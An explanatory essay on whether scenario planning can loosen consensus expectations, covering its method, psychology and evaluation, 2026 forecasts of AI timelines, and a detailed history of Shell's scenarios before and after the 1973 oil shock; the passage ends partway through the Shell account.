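# Can scenario planning break consensus narratives about AI trajectories?

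## What scenario planning is and how it is meant to change minds

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions whose results depend on an unpredictable future. An organisation works out a small set of contrasting futures, called scenarios, and tests its decisions against all of them instead of planning only for the likeliest one. Each scenario is a coherent account of one way things could unfold, meant to be plausible rather than a prediction. The French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute with close ties to the military) and the US armed forces took up the practice in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*). It then spread widely. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, 65% of companies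 expected to use it in 2011 (cited in Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013, *Living in the Futures*).

Advocates of scenario planning say it can weaken a group's attachment to its expected future, the single course of events it treats as settled when making decisions. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies building it and the governments trying to steer it may be planning on one expected future. They might expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, will arrive soon, perhaps through a take-off, a rapid acceleration of capability that usually begins when AI speeds up AI research. They might equally expect slow, ordinary progress. Scenario planning is a common recommendation. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that confident AI policies rest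 on hidden assumptions about which story is true, and that Washington needs a way to make decisions that account for several possible ones. In July 2026 the Partnership on AI gathered 46 people from AI laboratories, unions and civil society to look for actions that would hold up in both a "Slow" and a "Fast" 2030, as it recounts in *Planning for More Than One Future*. Judging whether scenario planning works means looking at its record, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

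### The method, step by step

*The current state of scenario development* (2007), a review in the journal *Foresight*, describes the most common confusion in the field as equating scenario development, the creation of stories about the future, with scenario planning, the much larger activity it is part of. The whole procedure can be illustrated with an invented case in which a county council must decide whether to build a large new secondary school in a port town.

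The work starts from that decision. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the British Government Office for Science advises planners to agree on a "scoping question" wide enough to allow for surprises. A team that asks about the future of the car will miss changes it would notice if it asked about mobility. The council asks how many school places the town will need over the next fifteen years. It then has to write down the future it already assumes, which is hard because often nobody has ever stated it. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call this assumed future the "ghost scenario" in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. At Fazer, a Finnish confectionery and bakery company, planners interviewed senior managers and identified fifteen assumptions that everyone agreed the business held. At the insurer Unum, planners found the assumptions in strategy documents and board minutes.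 In the port town, the assumption is that the shipyard, the largest employer, will keep hiring and young families will keep arriving.

Next the planners sort the forces at work by how much they matter and how certain they are. Some are predetermined elements, things that have already happened or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the article that made Shell's method famous, gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which the river will flood downstream within days. The council can count the children who will start secondary school over the next eleven years, because they are already alive. It cannot tell from that count how many of their families will still live in the town. That depends on whether the shipyard wins its next big order and whether the government builds a promised rail line to the nearest city.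 The order and the rail line are critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the outcome but whose course nobody knows.

Planners then build the scenarios, usually two to five. They often cross two critical uncertainties to form a two-by-two grid and write a story for each quadrant. The council's four scenarios are Boom Town (the yard stays and the line opens), Yard Town (the yard stays and no line opens), Commuter Town (the yard closes and the line opens) and Quiet Town (the yard closes and no line opens). Yard Town is the surprise-free scenario, in which present trends continue. Wack thought such a scenario rarely comes true but considered it essential, because managers who see none of their own outlook in the scenarios will feel threatened and reject them all.

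Testing comes next. The Toolkit has small groups take each plan into each scenario and mark it as robust, in need of modification or redundant. Where planners can put figures on the outcomes, they can also calculate regret, which is how much worse a chosen plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. If C(p, s) is the cost of plan p in scenario s, the regret of p in s is C(p, s) minus the lowest cost that any available plan achieves in s. With made-up costs in millions of pounds, and the regret in brackets, the council's table might look like this:

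| Plan | Boom Town | Yard Town | Commuter Town | Quiet Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the large school now | 50 (0) | 52 (0) | 56 (3) | 65 (45) |
| Only extend the old school | 85 (35) | 66 (14) | 53 (0) | 20 (0) |
| Build half, keep land for the rest | 58 (8) | 56 (4) | 55 (2) | 38 (18) |

The large school is the best plan for the future the council expects, but it does badly in Quiet Town, where it stands half empty. Although building half is not the best plan in any future, its largest regret is 18, compared with 45 and 35 for the other two plans. A plan like this, which does acceptably well across many futures, is called a robust strategy. In *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) likewise advise a company unsure whether to add a factory to build it in stages. Alongside such flexible investments, they describe "no regret" moves, which make sense in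 every scenario, so an organisation can commit to them at once. Buying the land is one such move, because the council needs it for either new building and can sell it in Quiet Town without much loss.

The last step is to decide what to watch. A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that starts a change of plan. If the transport ministry signs the rail contract, the council builds the second half; if the yard's order book is empty by a set date, the council sells the land. Under guidance from the New Zealand prime minister's department, DPMC, one purpose of the test is to identify the outside events that call for an adjustment and how officials will monitor them. Triggers are easier to write than to act on. At the Partnership on AI's workshop, some groups wanted expanded unemployment insurance to start automatically when conditions worsened, but others answered that governments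 have historically built such policies only when a crisis forced them to.

Some governments keep a permanent foresight unit to study possible futures. Others hold tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play decision makers in a crisis and discuss their moves. A tabletop usually teaches participants a good deal about one scenario, but comparing plans across several futures takes extra work outside the exercise.

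### Why a scenario is not a forecast

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that people can later score against what happened. If a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Nobody can score a scenario this way because its writers don't claim that it will happen.

Wack wrote that forecasts are usually about right, and "that is what makes them so dangerous", because people learn to trust them in quiet years and they then fail at the turning points, when the stakes are highest. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. According to the Government Office for Science, forecasts fail this way because most forecasting models project past trends forward and so assume that the whole system will keep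 working the same way, an assumption that gets worse as the horizon gets longer.

Many scenario planners go further and decline to assign probabilities at all. The same office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves the likelihood of its five scenarios out of scope, on the ground that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved with more data or calculation. The school example shows the drawback. Leaving aside Boom Town and Commuter Town, building half costs £4 million more than building the large school if Yard Town arrives, and saves £27 million if Quiet Town arrives. Building half is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of Quiet Town is above 4 in 31, or about 13%. A council that will not say whether the chance is nearer 2% or 40% cannot tell whether building half is sensible insurance or a waste of money. The scenario helps at an earlier stage, by bringing up Quiet Town as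 a possibility so that someone can estimate its probability.

Unlike scenarios, best, base and worst cases are made by moving one figure up and down, such as 1,100, 900 or 700 pupils. Wack dismissed the oil industry's equivalent, a price of $20 or $40 a barrel, as no help to decision makers. According to Futurescreening's (2015) summary of a study by Chermack and Coons, his papers explain that a single variable never moves alone in the real world. If the shipyard closes, pupil numbers fall, but so do house prices, which may draw in commuters. A "worst case" of 700 pupils includes none of this, and because it doesn't specify a cause, the council has no sign to watch for. Offering three cases can also turn the exercise back into a forecast. Wilkinson and Kupers report that when Shell's planners offered three scenarios, managers tended to choose the middle one as a best guess. Labelling futures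 "good" and "bad" causes a similar problem, so the Toolkit tells planners not to give the attractive name to the scenario they prefer.

### The psychology it is supposed to work on

In *Scenario Planning*, a 1995 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, Paul Schoemaker attributes planning on one future to three ordinary errors of judgement that lead people to predict too little change. Overconfidence makes them consider too narrow a range of outcomes. Anchoring makes them start from the present and adjust too little. Availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, makes it hard for them to give an unfamiliar future its proper weight.

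A vivid story is supposed to help by making an unfamiliar future easy to picture. In the abstract of a 1993 paper, Schoemaker suggests that scenarios may work by exploiting one bias to counteract another. The bias they exploit is the conjunction fallacy, which leads people to find a detailed story more probable than a bare statement contained in it, even though adding details cannot make a story more probable. "The yard loses its order to a foreign rival, lays off its apprentices and shuts" feels likelier than "the yard shuts". If scenarios persuade this way, they will persuade people of bad stories as readily as good ones. They can also backfire. Schoemaker found that asking people to think of reasons for extreme outcomes can narrow the ranges they estimate when they find those reasons hard to believe. Experiments have since tested these claims more directly.

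Scenario planning also targets a group's reluctance to voice dissent. A councillor who says that the shipyard will close is contradicting the leader and perhaps insulting half the town. It is easier to raise that possibility when the chair has asked the councillor to describe Quiet Town, because the councillor is then doing an assignment. Wilkinson and Kupers explain that a story is not a position, so nobody has to be for or against it. Ted Newland, who started Shell's scenario work, told them, "You are trying to manipulate people into being open-minded."

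This protection can end when the workshop does. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe an American transport company whose senior managers energetically debated scenarios for electric trucks but hesitated to present them to the top executives. One engineer explained that the team had learned to argue from evidence and data, and that its scenarios might come across as fiction.

### Four questions for every case

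Whether a scenario exercise really loosened an expected future, and whether anyone was better off for it, comes down to four questions.

1. Did anyone put another future before the people who decide?
2. Did those people come to find it credible?
3. Did a decision change?
4. Was the change for the better when the future arrived?

An exercise can pass one of these questions and fail the next. The electric-truck scenarios had trouble with the first. At an American city's water utility, which Schoemaker and Phadnis also describe, planners did hand their scenarios to operational managers, but most of the managers did not know what to do with them, and few people were interested when someone proposed a second round ten years later. Much respectable-looking work fails the third question. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies,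 most of which gave little detail on how the scenarios had informed their strategy. The chemical producer Alchemy got further. It tested its Asian supply-chain strategy against four scenarios around 2011, and by mid-2014 the initiatives that suited most of the scenarios were advancing smoothly while the company was suspending those that suited only one. This shows that Alchemy's decisions changed, but not that it did better than it would have done under its old strategy.

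There is less evidence for the questions further down the list. Minutes and presentations can settle the first question, but often the only evidence for the second is the memory of the people who ran the exercise, and they have an interest in the answer. The Toolkit acknowledges that it is hard to prove afterwards that a new idea, or a bad idea avoided, came from the futures work. Documents that people wrote before they knew the outcome are therefore better evidence than recollections.

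The fourth question is there because the consensus may be right. Wack granted that forecasts often work, since the world does not always change. Suppose the shipyard wins its order and no railway comes. The council that built half a school has spent £4 million more than it needed to. If a gripping account of Quiet Town had persuaded it to extend the old building instead, it would be £14 million worse off. Breaking the consensus would then have lost the town money. Shell's planners wrote scenarios in which their own warning came five or fifteen years too early, so that they could measure the regret of having heeded it.

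However, one outcome cannot settle the matter. Someone who insures against fire and never has one has not made a mistake, and a council that built half a school may have been sensible even if the yard thrives. The answer depends on both what happened and what the decision makers could reasonably have known when they chose.

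## How far expectations about AI agree

By late 2026, laboratory leaders, AI researchers, professional forecasters, governments and the public had different expectations about AI, and their dates for human-level AI were decades apart. But many of the people who follow the field most closely had recently settled on dates between 2027 and 2030.

### The dates

By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of an AI take-off. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

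In November 2026 several outside forecasters moved towards the laboratories' view. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent three months inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named METR's report as their biggest single reason. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Three days after that, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also cited METR when he announced that he had changed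 his mind, and he gives his full argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

Others still expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil argued for one in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Patel's podcast, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The most distant dates come from a survey of AI researchers cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) called it the most recent large survey, but the researchers answered it in 2023.

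| Who | Event | Earlier view | Latest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would choose AI researchers over the world's best human ones | Even odds before 2029, from its most bullish member | Likely in 2027 |
| Sentinel (Croxton) | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel (Patel) | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | At least "the better part of a decade" away | By 2030 |
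| Ege Erdil (Patel) | Full automation | Not given | Median of 2040 |
| Surveyed AI researchers (Sarma and colleagues) | Machines outperform humans at every task | Even odds by 2060 (2022 survey) | Even odds by 2047 (2023 survey) |

These dates make the disagreement look larger than it is. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that civilisation needs a workable plan in either case. A median of 2040 is compatible with a 20% chance of something much earlier. Similarly, the researchers who gave even odds by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027. A planner who wrote down only the median would miss the chance of early arrival, which matters most for contingency planning.

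The agreement that formed in November is also weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests, because several of them were reacting to the same report about one company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that many were only making updates they should have made months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

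### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the spread comes from definitions. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but did not expect all labour to be automated until 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues add that reframing a single definition in a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

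Estimates also depend on the method used. In early 2026, prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s, well before the survey's. Even one group can get different dates for the same event by changing its method. Lifland and colleagues got a median of February 2027 for the AI researcher when they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution, and mid-2028 when they instead extended the trend in how much laboratory staff say AI speeds up their work.

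Some of the disagreement is real. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They trace these differences to three disputes: whether current approaches will keep improving as companies scale them up, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast capability will grow once AI speeds up AI research.

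Nobody can yet settle these disputes by comparing track records on AGI, because no AGI forecast has come due the way weather forecasts do every day. RAND's reviewers list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But forecasters have made many shorter-range predictions about test scores and revenue, and those have started to come due.

### The record of the last 18 months

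In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of such predictions with what happened and found that nearly every group had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted well.

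Many of the scored forecasts come from a panel that has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. They were not careless guesses. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Todd, who joined the panel that August and was more bullish than most of its members, still fell far behind events on the hardest tests:

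- On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%. AI had reached 53% a year before that.
- Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI agents would complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. They did so in April.
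- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Researchers made the largest forecasting error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading conferences answered a newer survey than the one RAND used. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

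Even the AI Futures Project did not expect AI to speed up progress as much as METR's report later implied. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's report implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

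Sceptics have also done badly. The writer Ed Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Dan Luu points out in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Meta's revenue then grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. This is evidence about the business of large technology companies, but only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

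There is some evidence on the other side. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. These included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. The website also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd advises people to expect roughly that delay. *AI 2027* was too fast on its measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

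Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. So forecasters generally underestimated what AI systems can do and what their makers earn, but not the effect on the wider economy.

Past misses don't imply that the next error will go the same way. Todd traces many of the early misses to one question, whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last or fade. Forecasters who assumed something in between were wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so their misses are closer to one mistake than to several separate ones. Anyone who now corrects for it by making every predicted date earlier is betting that the trend will not slow.

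### Agreement about the story

People can agree about when AGI will arrive and disagree about how, or the reverse. Kokotajlo and Erdil expect AGI at very different dates, but both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be needed.

The most widely shared story is that AI development is a race. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage. The signatories see the same pressure but want Washington to help build the means for everyone to slow down together. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert judged that this could be even harder than negotiating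 the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

The American public has different priorities. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. Polls like this measure what people want, which is not always what they expect. Researchers' wishes, at least, have moved in the same direction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

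A second common story is that AI will improve quickly but change ordinary work slowly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) took up a comment from a reader who uses AI at work every day and said that rapid automation "is not what I am seeing at all". People with these different views do not always meet. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a conference in Berkeley where many participants were convinced that AGI was near and people who think AI practically useless were poorly represented.

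In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev (2025) compare the stories about AI in three manifestos: one from an institute that warns of human extinction, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, and one from a group concerned with present harms such as surveillance and bias. They conclude that all three camps treat AI's path as predetermined, and that this narrows the policies each will consider. One text per camp is weak evidence, and their own reading of the third manifesto partly contradicts the conclusion, since they find that its writers think people can reshape AI or reject it. Their evidence on governments is stronger. It comes from an earlier study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

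Foreign policy specialists seem to have no common story about AI. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published a survey of 350 of them about the world in 2035. They disagreed on almost everything except that governments are failing to keep pace, that the future of frontier AI capabilities is highly uncertain, and that AI labs are gaining power.

Scenario planners would therefore have to challenge different assumptions for different audiences. A ministry that plans on slow change needs a believable account of a take-off in 2027, and a laboratory that plans on the take-off needs one in which progress stalls or governments halt it. Without using scenario planning, Mowshowitz argues much the same, that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. After November's revisions, Mowshowitz worried that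 some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sarma and colleagues count reflexivity, the effect a forecast has on the outcome it predicts, among the limitations of AGI forecasting. If the council in the port town announced that the shipyard was going to close, for example, apprentices might leave for other work, making the closure more likely. Sarma and colleagues note that models of AI progress increasingly shape investment. Elsewhere in the review, they treat investment as a useful signal because investors are betting their own money on their beliefs. Both points can be true, but if investors are spending because they believe the forecasts, their spending is not independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

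Governments can get caught in the same loop. The study of four countries' policy documents describes a "lock-in" effect, in which a state that has promised an AI future and invested in it has to deliver that future and needs returns on its investment. A race can sustain itself similarly, because each side speeds up when it expects the other to do so.

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 date partly to argue for a pause. If governments listen, AI will probably not replace the best human researchers in 2027. But the forecast applies only if there is no deliberate slowdown, so a pause would leave it untested rather than wrong.

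## Shell's scenarios and the oil shocks

At the end of the 1960s, oil companies agreed about their future far more closely than AI forecasters do now. Demand for oil had always grown faster than the economy, and Shell's managers assumed this would continue. Wack, who directed Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, sums up their outlook as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets". In October 1973, Arab producers cut supplies during the Yom Kippur War while OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, was raising its prices, and the price of oil soon roughly quadrupled. Shell's planners had been describing futures of this kind to managers since 1971, and their foresight became the most famous success in scenario planning.

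Most of the people who tell this story took part in it, and they contradict one another. Wack's 1985 article is the standard version. Michael Jefferson, who joined the scenario team as Shell's chief economist in January 1974, kept its internal scenario books. He quotes from them in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) and is much less flattering about Wack. Two historians have also worked from archives, Turnbull from Wack's papers and British government files in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022), and Andersson from the Shell scenario records at Oxford in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021).

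### Four scenarios that changed nothing

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a system for planning every stage of the business from the oil well to the petrol station. It looked six years ahead, one in detail and five in outline, and Wack thought its designers had unconsciously built it for a world of more of the same. Turnbull points out that because the system extrapolated from past performance, it could not have predicted an event like the founding of OPEC in 1960.

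A six-year planning horizon was too short for an oil company's projects, so Shell's planners studied the year 2000, and a dozen of the largest operating companies and business sectors then looked fifteen years ahead. Both exercises suggested that the oil market would swing from oversupply to a sellers' market, the world would turn to the Gulf for additional oil, and the Gulf governments would hold down production to make their one valuable resource last. By Wack's account, Shell had reached its main conclusion before it tried scenario planning in 1971, but it lacked managers who would act on it. The sequence is less clear-cut in Andersson's account, which dates the first scenario exercise to 1967, when Wack and Shell's Ted Newland looked ahead to 2000 with Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist.

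The planners showed top management four scenarios in 1971. The surprise-free one came almost unchanged from the old planning system. In another, the governments of the producing countries tripled their tax per barrel when the Tehran agreement, which fixed that tax, came up for renegotiation in 1975. The other two described slow economic growth and a shift from oil to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios were good by the usual standards, since they covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but they led to no decisions. Wack says that managers in many companies ask "So what!" when they reach this point.

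He does not blame them for it. Shell's directors were used to uncertainty, and they often had to decide whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration that might find nothing. But in those cases geologists gave them theories, surveys and comparisons with similar rock formations. The four scenarios listed possible outcomes but gave the directors no way to judge which ones could actually happen.

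### The three miracles

The planners asked what each party in the oil market wanted. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, so an Iranian government acting in its own interest would stop expanding production and start raising prices. By the oil companies' logic, Saudi Arabia had to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would bring in more money than it could usefully spend. Inflation would reduce the value of money in a bank, but not of oil left in the ground. The planners found no exporter with both large reserves and a large capacity to spend the income. So the governments that everyone was counting on to increase supply had no reason to do so.

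According to Turnbull, Wack and Newland also held a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, France, where they deliberately frustrated senior executives for four or five days, hoping the tension would make them receptive. The crisis scenario interested the executives most.

In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios to top management, in two families. In the A family, oil supply broke down around 1975, when the Tehran agreement was due for renegotiation. The three A scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with the shortage. For the B family, the team started from the managers' hope that there would somehow be enough oil, and worked out what would have to happen for them to be right.

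In B1, ten years of slow growth kept demand within supply. A boom was already beginning, and the planners doubted that any government would put up with so much unemployment. B2 assumed that the world would muddle through. The planners could not justify it rationally, but they included it because the worst does not always happen. They called B3 the "three-miracles" scenario, because oil stayed plentiful only if three extremely unlikely things happened together:

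- Explorers found enough new oil everywhere. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the reserves that 1985 demand required at 30% in each oil province. If there were four such provinces, and success in one did not affect the others, the chance of success in all four would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 1%.
- All the major producing countries happily ran down their reserves to suit their customers, even those that would have to leave the proceeds in a bank.
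- Nothing went wrong. With production at its limit there would be no spare capacity to cover a war in the region, an accident or an unexpected peak in demand.

Detail can make a story too persuasive, but Shell's planners used it to make one less believable. A manager who had assumed that supplies would hold up could now see the conditions this required and how unlikely they were to occur together. Wack credits the B family of scenarios with winning top managers' attention, because it left many of them without an argument.

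Top management extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies. The planners then presented the scenarios to the next level of managers in long meetings with appreciative audiences, and thought they had won many of them over. Over the following months, they found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Wack does not explain how he arrived at that fraction, but it is one of the more believable numbers in the story because it counts against his own work.

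### Rapids and phantoms

Wack concluded that writing a good document had been the wrong goal, because managers decide using a mental model of how the world works, and a scenario that doesn't change that model won't change their decisions. For 1973, the planners therefore made the oil disruption their surprise-free scenario instead of one possibility among several. They were sure it would come, though they didn't know when, how high prices would go or how people would react.

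Growth in late 1972 and early 1973 was faster than at any time since the Korean War, and few executives wanted to stop building refineries and tankers. The planners responded with the two scenarios they used to measure regret, one delaying the disruption by five years and the other by fifteen. They called these scenarios "phantoms" because they considered them illusions.

The two delays matched the timescales of a new oil facility, which typically took about five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay for itself. If a manager cancelled a refinery because of the planners' warning and the crisis came after five years, Shell would have lost little, because the refinery would have opened just as demand faltered. If the crisis came after fifteen years, the regret would have been much larger, because the refinery would have had time to pay for itself. Wack's article contains no figures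 for either case, so it is impossible to tell how much the calculation swayed anyone.

The planners also tailored the message to each audience. They told exploration and production managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers that they were about to join a low-growth industry. Because nobody knew when the shock would come, the planners simulated it before, during and after an economic downturn, which led Shell to prepare for a worse recession than it would otherwise have expected.

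Wack calls the 1973 scenarios a success and adds that the events of October converted any managers who still had doubts. This makes the effect of the scenarios hard to separate from the effect of the crisis, and the dates make it harder. Wilkinson and Kupers record that Shell issued six scenarios in January 1973 and two more, focused on the likelihood of an energy shortage, nine months later, which would be October, the month of the embargo. Jefferson adds that the term "the Rapids" first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974, although Wack presents it as the central image of the 1973 set. Presentations may well have used the image before it reached print, and Andersson dates the start of work on the Rapids scenarios to 1971. Even so, most of Shell's managers had very little time between the redesigned scenarios and the embargo.

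### How close the numbers came

The scenario books allow a check that doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

| Date | Figure | Dollars per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Highest price in a Shell planning study, for 1975 | 2.75 |
| January 1971 | Highest price in the same study, for 1985 | 3.50 |
| January 1973 | Shell's highest scenario, "Energy Crisis" | 6.15 |
| Early 1974 | Actual price | About 9 to 12 |
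| 1975 | Actual price | 13 |

The three Shell figures come from Jefferson. The early 1974 price is an estimate from two accounts. Turnbull describes a fourfold rise, which gives about $9 if the starting price was the $2.20 that British officials were using as current. Jefferson recalls that the rise matched his expectation, and he had earlier guessed $10 to $12. The 1971 study's title refers to the governments' "take" from each barrel, so its ceilings may have covered only that part of the price, in which case the miss was smaller than it looks.

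The planners correctly predicted a jump in oil prices, but the increase went well beyond their most extreme scenario, in which oil reached nearly three times its recent price. They expected the jump around 1975, but it came in 1973. They also did not predict that a war would trigger it, though they had recognized in the third miracle how little protection there would be if one broke out.

*The man who saw the future*, journalist Art Kleiner's 2003 profile of Wack in strategy+business, describes the planners talking of oil prices as high as $10 before the crisis. Someone at Shell may have said so, but the highest price in the January 1973 book is $6.15.

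Because of this error in size, Shell's operating companies underestimated how badly the shock would hurt economic growth and push up inflation. Jefferson objected that the estimates still circulating in January 1974 were too optimistic. He also notes that many people at Shell, including most of his colleagues on the scenario team, worried that the oil exporters would be unable to recycle their huge surpluses, but recycling turned out not to be a serious problem.

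### What Shell did differently

Shell changed some decisions before October 1973. According to Kleiner, parts of the company began to restore ordinary cost-saving measures that it had dropped during the years of rapid growth. Shell was already less centralised than its main rivals, and Wack says it decentralised further because the planners expected the shock to hit each country differently. Kleiner and Wack give no dates or figures for these changes.

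The best-documented case of the early scenarios leading to a large investment ended in failure. One of the 1971 scenarios gave coal and nuclear power a much larger share of the world's energy, on the reasoning that higher oil prices would make both worth developing. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out Shell's share. Jimmy Davidson, who ran Shell's group planning department, later recalled that the work of Newland and his close colleagues "resulted directly" in the company's investments in coal and nuclear power.

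This failure came from the planners' mistakes about nuclear construction times and costs. They had also underestimated how expensive oil would become, but that error should have worked in nuclear power's favor. Jefferson reports that some people saw clear warnings about long lead times as early as 1971. The scenarios had weakened the belief that oil would stay cheap, but they had also encouraged a new belief about what would replace it, which the company tested less rigorously.

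Restraint in refining and chemicals worked out better. Jefferson says the scenario team greatly influenced those businesses, mostly by discouraging heavy investment when prospects were poor. In 1975 the chemicals business was considering a large expansion to meet a recovery in demand. Jefferson convinced its planners that customers were only rebuilding their stocks. In 1981, when senior managers wanted a rationale for more refining capacity in Europe, he used a scenario named "Hard Times" to talk the planners out of it.

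These decisions probably saved Shell money. Wack reproduces a forecast of world oil demand that another major oil company made in 1978, and actual demand in 1984 fell far outside its range. A company that had built refineries to meet the forecast demand would have had too many. But Jefferson's two examples are his own recollections of arguments he won, and both date from after the first oil shock, when managers had reason to distrust forecasts of growth.

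### The planners' own expected future

The scenario team's success gave it authority, and its leaders had favourite futures. In October 1974 the team issued two long-term scenarios. A New Belle Epoque described a return to the peace, prosperity and European influence of the late nineteenth century, and World of Internal Contradictions was much gloomier. Jefferson says Wack and Newland took the Belle Epoque seriously, while most of the others saw little or no reason for such optimism.

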